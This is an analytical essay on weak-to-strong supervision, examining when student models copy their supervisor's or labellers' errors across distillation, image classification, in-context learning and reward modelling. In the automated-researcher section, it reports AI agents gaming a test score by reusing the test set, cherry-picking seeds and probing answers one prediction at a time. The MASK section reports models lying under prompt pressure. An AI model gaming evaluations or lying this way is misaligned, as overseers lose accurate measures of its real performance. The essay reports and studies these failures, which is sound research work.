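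The benefit depends on how much training the student gets. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation was more efficient than ordinary pretraining on text, but only up to a certain number of tokens or amount of computing power. This threshold rises with the student's size. With enough data, distillation can't produce a lower loss than ordinary training. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, the study also shows that as teacher-labelled examples are added, the student's gain over its teacher eventually shrinks towards zero, even when the student is much larger. They consider this the first evidence at this scale for the upper limit in their own theory.

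Other experiments seem to favour more labels. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as training that brings a student closer to its teacher but further from the truth. To measure it, they used a third language model, the oracle, whose responses counted as the truth. They trained the teacher on the oracle's responses and the student on the teacher's, then measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

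Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's responses. It disappeared when the teacher or the student generated new responses throughout training. More varied prompts and a larger fixed set also reduced it. Early in training, the student's distance from its teacher fell along a smooth polynomial curve, and hacking began when the distance departed from that curve. Developers could watch for that departure without ground truth.

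The two findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of error. A student trained many times on a small set of responses can overfit to that set, and new responses prevent this. They don't prevent the student from learning the teacher's consistent errors, because the new responses contain the same errors. A developer who reduces the number of weak labels to avoid copying should therefore also reduce the number of passes over them.

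The student's starting point also matters. In ordinary distillation, a student that approaches its better teacher usually also approaches the truth. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the simplest case of teacher hacking is a student that starts closer to the truth than its teacher. A pretrained strong student may be in that position. If so, new labels would not be enough to prevent hacking, because a student that came to match its teacher would move away from the truth.

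### What a limit costs

A limit that blocks the supervisor's errors can also keep the student from learning parts of the task. In the projection formula, it reduces the inherited error but adds to the missed target. In the OpenAI experiments, a probe on the pretrained model scored 10 points below full fine-tuning even when both were trained on ground truth. A probe trained on weak labels would therefore have to copy far fewer errors than a fully fine-tuned student to make up the difference.

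If researchers apply the same limit to the ceiling model, PGR can rise even when the student becomes less accurate. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 70%, the student 78% and the ceiling model 87%, for a PGR of 0.47. Suppose a strict limit lowers the ceiling to 80% and the student to 76%. The PGR rises to 0.6, but measured against the original ceiling, it falls to 0.35.

Limiting a student's capacity can also make it harder for the student to benefit from a better supervisor. Busbridge and colleagues found that better teachers were harder for students to imitate, and that beyond a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both a model's size and how well it can be trained.

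Limiting the student does less harm if pretraining has already taught it the difficult parts of the task. Moniri and Hassani analyse a target with an easy part specific to the task and a hard part common to many tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A pretrained student can learn that part from the weak labels and keep its existing knowledge of the hard part. Keeping the student close to its pretrained state might help preserve this knowledge, but limiting what it can represent could remove it.

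General limits are also poor at preventing a student from learning shortcuts. A preference for longer answers is simple to represent, so it can survive a limit that removes a subtle ability such as recognising sarcasm. A limit aimed at a known error does less harm to a model's other abilities. Fein and colleagues applied one by removing the direction for length from a reward model's features, but they had to know about the error first.

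Choosing how strictly to limit the student raises the same problem as choosing when to stop training. If the supervisor's errors are systematic, a student that copies them scores better on held-out weak labels, so choosing a limit by that score tends to give one too loose to prevent copying. A small set of correct labels would allow a fairer comparison of limits, provided it includes enough questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

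## Does copying grow with the student's capability?

In OpenAI's experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less, at least by the usual measure, but some results from image recognition and prompting suggest the opposite. Larger students might copy more because a more capable student can represent more of its supervisor's error function, and because larger networks memorise wrong labels faster.

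### Larger students repeated fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues trained students of different sizes on labels from the same supervisor. On the language tasks, larger students agreed less with the supervisor, especially on the questions it had got wrong. In chess and reward modelling, overall agreement also fell as students got larger.

The paper is inconsistent about early stopping. Its main text says that larger students copied less even without early stopping, but an appendix says that the language runs used early stopping on held-out weak labels. Early stopping probably doesn't explain why larger students copied less, because stopping on weak labels selects the checkpoint that agrees most with the supervisor, and the chess and reward-modelling runs had no early stopping.

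Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. A small model's mistakes depend partly on peculiarities of its weights, and a larger model may have no features that match them.

Larger models also make fewer mistakes of their own, so the damage from copying can grow even as the copying rate falls. In the following example, the supervisor gets 300 questions wrong, and each student has a control of the same size trained on ground truth.

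| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats | 220 (73%) | 160 (53%) |
| Supervisor's mistakes that the control also makes | 190 (63%) | 90 (30%) |
| Excess | 30 (10 points) | 70 (23 points) |

The larger student has a lower error-copying rate, but the weak labels damaged it more than twice as much. OpenAI's agreement graphs correspond only to the first row.

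PGR gives some information about the missing rows, because it includes the ceiling model:

accuracy lost to weak labels = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor)

On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. The students' shortfall from the ceiling could still have grown, because the ceiling rose too. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, a student with a PGR of 0.3 falls 7 points short of the ceiling, but if the gap is 25 points, a student with a PGR of 0.5 falls 12.5 points short.

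In reward modelling, the loss from weak supervision almost certainly grew with student size. Students almost never recovered more than a fifth of the gap, so a larger gap meant a larger loss. Some of this loss may not come from copying, since poor labels can also fail to teach the task. But larger students didn't lose less from weak supervision, even though they agreed less with the supervisor.

Later experiments on open models don't settle the question. The students that Goel and colleagues trained all had seven to nine billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to reveal a trend. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* varied the sizes of both teacher and student, but it studied pretraining, with 50 billion tokens for each model. Smaller teachers still improved their students' predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text and their scores on other tasks. But on text like the training data, the largest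 student, with eight billion parameters, did worse with every smaller teacher than with none. This is consistent with weak teachers harming larger students more, though the scores don't separate copied errors from other causes of the decline.

### Chess puzzles and frozen image features

In chess, PGR was lower for larger students. It could exceed 0.4 when student and supervisor were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students of much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning.

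The lower PGR is not necessarily evidence of more copying, because agreement with the supervisor fell at the same time. Both can fall because a chess position has many possible wrong moves. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles. A smaller student solves 38% and its ceiling model 50%, for a PGR of 0.4. A larger student solves 40% and its ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.2. The larger student falls further short of its ceiling, but it may choose the supervisor's wrong moves less often because many of its mistakes are different ones.

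Chess also differed from the language tasks in ways that could affect copying. The students trained for five epochs instead of two, and on hard labels instead of soft ones. Their pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, who did not necessarily make the best moves, so some of the supervisor's wrong moves may have been easy for the students to predict.

Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by training models in steps. The weak supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for the next model, and so on through two intermediate sizes. The largest students benefited most. The method helped only slightly in early tests on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds a filter to such a chain. It uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which weak labels are correct, and trains the student on the labels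 it selects. The chain's advantage over direct training appeared as the students grew.

Burns and colleagues also ran a small experiment on ImageNet with AlexNet as the supervisor. The students were linear probes on two networks pretrained with DINO, which uses no class labels.

| Network under the student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 | 3.0 |
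| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 | 10.7 |

The student with better features was more accurate, but the weak labels lowered its accuracy by over three times as many points as they lowered the other student's. Two networks of different designs can't establish a trend, and the experiment didn't measure agreement.

### Image classifiers and wrong human labels

The most direct evidence that larger models copy more comes from ordinary image classifiers, which learn from labels that people made or checked. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test data of ten datasets. For ImageNet they used its validation set:

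1. A ResNet-50 classified the 50,000 images, and an algorithm flagged 5,440 whose labels looked wrong given its predictions.
2. Five online workers judged each flagged image. They could choose the original label, the network's preferred label, both or neither.
3. For 1,428 images, most workers chose the network's label, which became the corrected label.
4. Northcutt and colleagues compared the answers of 34 pretrained networks with both sets of labels.

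None of the networks had trained on these images, so a network that often gave the original wrong labels must have learned some pattern behind them. The table shows some of the results. All the networks shown except NASNet-large come from the same software library.

| Network | Gave the original, wrong label | Gave the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
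| ResNet-34 | 13.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 14.6% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 15.3% | 70.5% |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |

The first column of figures is an error-copying rate, which rises steadily with size within the ResNet family. NASNet-large ranked first of the 34 networks on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first.

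Correcting the labels barely changed the models' rankings on the full validation set, because images with corrected labels made up only about 3% of it. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images at random to raise that share. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when the share reached 9%.

How the errors were found could have influenced this result. An image entered the comparison only if a ResNet-50's prediction differed from the original label and people then accepted that prediction. This leaves out any errors that the ResNet-50 had learned to reproduce. It also favours networks that make the same predictions as the ResNet-50, since its predictions became the corrected labels.

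Other copies of ResNet-50, the flagging network's design, did not consistently score well, though they should have if this bias explained everything. The two among the 34 networks ranked 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. Their scores differed by 7 points, about as much as the better copy's differed from NASNet-large's, so details of training and software can matter as much as size.

The trend is also uneven. AlexNet, one of the weakest networks, came last on the corrected labels. Among the plain VGG networks, the 19-layer version did slightly better than the 11-layer one. ResNet-18 was almost 9 points ahead of the next-best network. The trend disappeared when Northcutt and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a network's top five guesses.

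They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where a VGG network flagged the errors, but that comparison used only 18 images. VGG-11 gave the corrected label for 12 of them and VGG-19 for 7.

A fairer test would include errors that the flagging network missed. Experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images and judged that 3.2% should have had the alternative label. That rate implies about 1,400 more errors among the unflagged images, roughly as many as in the original comparison. If larger networks also reproduced more of these missed errors, the flagging method couldn't explain that result.

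Northcutt and colleagues do not establish the cause. Larger networks may fit systematic errors in the training labels more closely. Alternatively, developers may have chosen their designs and settings by accuracy on this same validation set, errors included. In that case, the copying would come from how developers selected networks rather than from how any one network was trained.

### Flipped labels in a prompt

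In-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, offers a simple test of whether a model follows wrong labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) gave models 16 examples per class on six two-answer tasks and reversed every label, so that positive reviews, for example, were labeled "negative". It scored the answers against the correct labels. A model's accuracy would fall well below 50% if it followed the examples and stay at its usual level if it ignored them.

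The accuracy of small models changed little. The largest models followed the examples, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Instruction tuning also limited the drop. The pretrained version of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions didn't fall below guessing.

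Newer results don't give a clear size threshold. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't reverse the meanings of labels. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from over 90% accuracy to 47 or 48% on two sets of film reviews. It no longer reliably followed the labels' usual meanings, but it hadn't adopted the reversed ones either. The paper's main result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the correct label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

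Other studies found that small models can follow flipped labels in some conditions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks, and *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found the same for an 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step before answering. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found the same internal components behind the behaviour at every size. More of these components took part in larger models, so the ability seems to grow gradually with size.

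Larger models are not much better at recognising when examples mislead them. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the ability of Qwen3 base models to learn from ordinary examples rose from 45% at 0.6 billion parameters to 72% at 14 billion. Over the same range, the rate at which they kept to the facts despite misleading examples fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. A much more capable model, Qwen3.8-Max, ranked third among the frontier models tested but still followed the misleading context 53% of the time.

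*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. In its simplified models, a larger network uses more features of its input, including noisy or harmful ones learned in pretraining, so wrong labels in the prompt disrupt its predictions more. If pretraining contained no such noise, larger and smaller models would be equally robust.

Prompting tests differ from weak-to-strong training because the model may treat the examples as instructions to follow. Flipping every label is also the simplest systematic error. Fine-tuning can teach a model this error even where prompting fails. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very poorly with flipped labels on a navigation task, and fine-tuning did much better. So a model that rarely copies errors from a prompt may still learn them in training.

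### Human falsehoods

Language models can also copy errors from the text they are pretrained on. The 2022 benchmark TruthfulQA tests this with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, mostly about things many people wrongly believe. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that larger models tended to be less truthful in the original study. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) attributes this to models mimicking human misconceptions. A model that predicts human text better will also predict people's false answers better.

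The trend for newer models depends on what researchers measure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared 27 models from five families. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but less honest when a prompt pressured them to lie. The rank correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60. Because the pressure came from the prompt, these results don't show that the models had absorbed human misconceptions.

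### Why human errors may be easier to copy

The strongest reason to expect more copying in future systems is that they will probably predict people well. Fine-tuning on human labels would only have to teach them to output those predictions, whereas a student trained on a small model's labels first has to learn that model's quirks. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two students equally good at the task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalise worse.

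A Bayesian calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time, and a student considers two explanations of the reviewer's labels. The first is that they are the correct answers with 30% random errors. The second is that they are whatever the reviewer would say, which the student can predict 95% of the time. On average, each label favours the second explanation by:

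(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) − (0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.41

If pretraining has made the student favour the first explanation by 1,000 to 1, the labels have to overcome log odds of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This takes about 17 labels. Overcoming odds of a million to one would take only about 34. But if the student could predict the reviewer only 72% of the time, each label would contribute about 0.018, and overcoming 1,000-to-1 odds would take almost 390 labels.

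Fine-tuning isn't Bayesian updating, so the actual numbers would differ. But the calculation shows why a preference for correct answers may only delay imitation, and why a student that predicts its supervisor better needs fewer labels to start copying.

A stronger student won't necessarily learn to imitate its supervisor, even if its hypotheses include all of the supervisor's. Suppose a supervisor can't decide whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. If it guesses each toss separately, its labels will be a random mixture of heads and tails. A student with only the same two hypotheses can't reproduce this mixture. It would also need the hypothesis of a fair coin, which isn't among the supervisor's hypotheses.

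How hard the supervisor is to imitate depends on how it chooses among its hypotheses, each of which produces only heads or only tails. If it settles on one hypothesis and labels every toss with it, the student can match the labels exactly. If it chooses again for each toss, the student has to predict the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its beliefs. So a student may need to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it, just as emulating an old games console takes a more powerful computer. Copying could then be low for moderately strong students and high for very strong ones.

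This reasoning also suggests limiting the total influence of the weak labels as a remedy. If each label doubles the odds in favour of imitation, ten are enough to overcome initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, and reducing the influence of every label equally only increases the number needed. But if the influence of successive labels shrinks fast enough that together they can never shift the odds by more than a factor of 100, the student will still favour the correct answers by at least 10 to 1. To set the limit, a developer would have to know roughly how strongly the student favoured the correct answers at the start, and the limit wouldn't help a student that had no initial preference for them.

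Burns and colleagues propose a more realistic test of the argument, in which children of about eight or nine would label data for today's strongest models. These models would then learn from a kind of supervisor whose mistakes they may be able to predict.

### Automated research on weak supervision

Better training methods might overcome a supervisor's errors even if ordinary training leads the student to copy them. Anthropic tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a small supervisor and a small student to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

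Several of the agents' methods used the student's knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, used signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the pretrained student agreed to estimate how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example. It combined this estimate with the student's predictions to revise the labels, then repeated the process as the student improved. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal features. This second method might keep a systematic error if those features make the error easy to predict.

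A PGR of 0.97 means that the student trained on weak labels did almost as well overall as one trained on correct labels, but the score may be too high. The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, so the test set also served as a validation set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code.

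The gain didn't carry over to a production-scale trial. Wen and colleagues took the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They explain that the pretrained model's own preferences on this data were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped.

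The trial used a different dataset and didn't include the method that had reached 0.97, so it isn't a clean test of whether copying grows with the student's size. It does suggest that the student must be able to make usable predictions of its own before the labels can be corrected.

### Ability to copy and tendency to copy

Greater capability can increase how much a student could copy with enough training while reducing how much it does copy in a particular experiment. This distinction resolves much of the conflict over whether copying grows with capability.

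Suppose the share of the supervisor's mistakes that a student repeats because of the weak labels follows this curve, where n is the number of labels:

copying = limit × n / (n + h)

The limit represents the student's ability to copy, and h is the number of labels the student needs to reach half that limit. In this invented example, the smaller student has a limit of 50% and an h of 2,000. The larger student can represent more of the errors, so its limit is 90%, but it also favors the correct answers more strongly, so its h is 20,000.

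| Weak labels | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 36% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 75% |

Larger students would copy less than smaller ones in an experiment with 5,000 labels, but more in one with 100,000. OpenAI's language experiments used modest datasets and at most two epochs, but Busbridge and colleagues trained students on up to 512 billion tokens, enough for students larger than their teachers to lose their whole advantage.

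The type of error affects both numbers. A small model's peculiar mistakes may have a high h for a larger student, which would explain OpenAI's trend. A preference for longer answers is easy for any pretrained student to find, so size may make little difference, and none if the prompt states the supervisor's answer. Human errors could have a lower h for larger students, because those students predict people better. If the larger student's h were 1,000 instead of 20,000, it would copy 45% of the mistakes after 1,000 labels, compared with 17% for the smaller one. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, since people made or checked the labels and the networks trained on more than a million images. But they don't confirm it, because those networks weren't pretrained students of a weak supervisor.

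With a fixed supervisor, a larger student also means a larger capability gap, which further complicates comparisons. In reward modelling, students much more capable than their supervisor lost accuracy during training, yet larger students still agreed less with the supervisor at the end. Both findings can hold if a larger student starts out repeating fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a smaller one does, then picks up more as it trains. For example, the larger student might go from repeating 40% of them to 50%, while the smaller student stays near 65%.

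Separating these effects would require training several sizes of student from one model family on the same supervisor's labels, with a ground-truth control at each size and a wide range of label counts. Running the experiment once with a small model's labels and once with human labels would show whether human errors are easier for larger students to copy.
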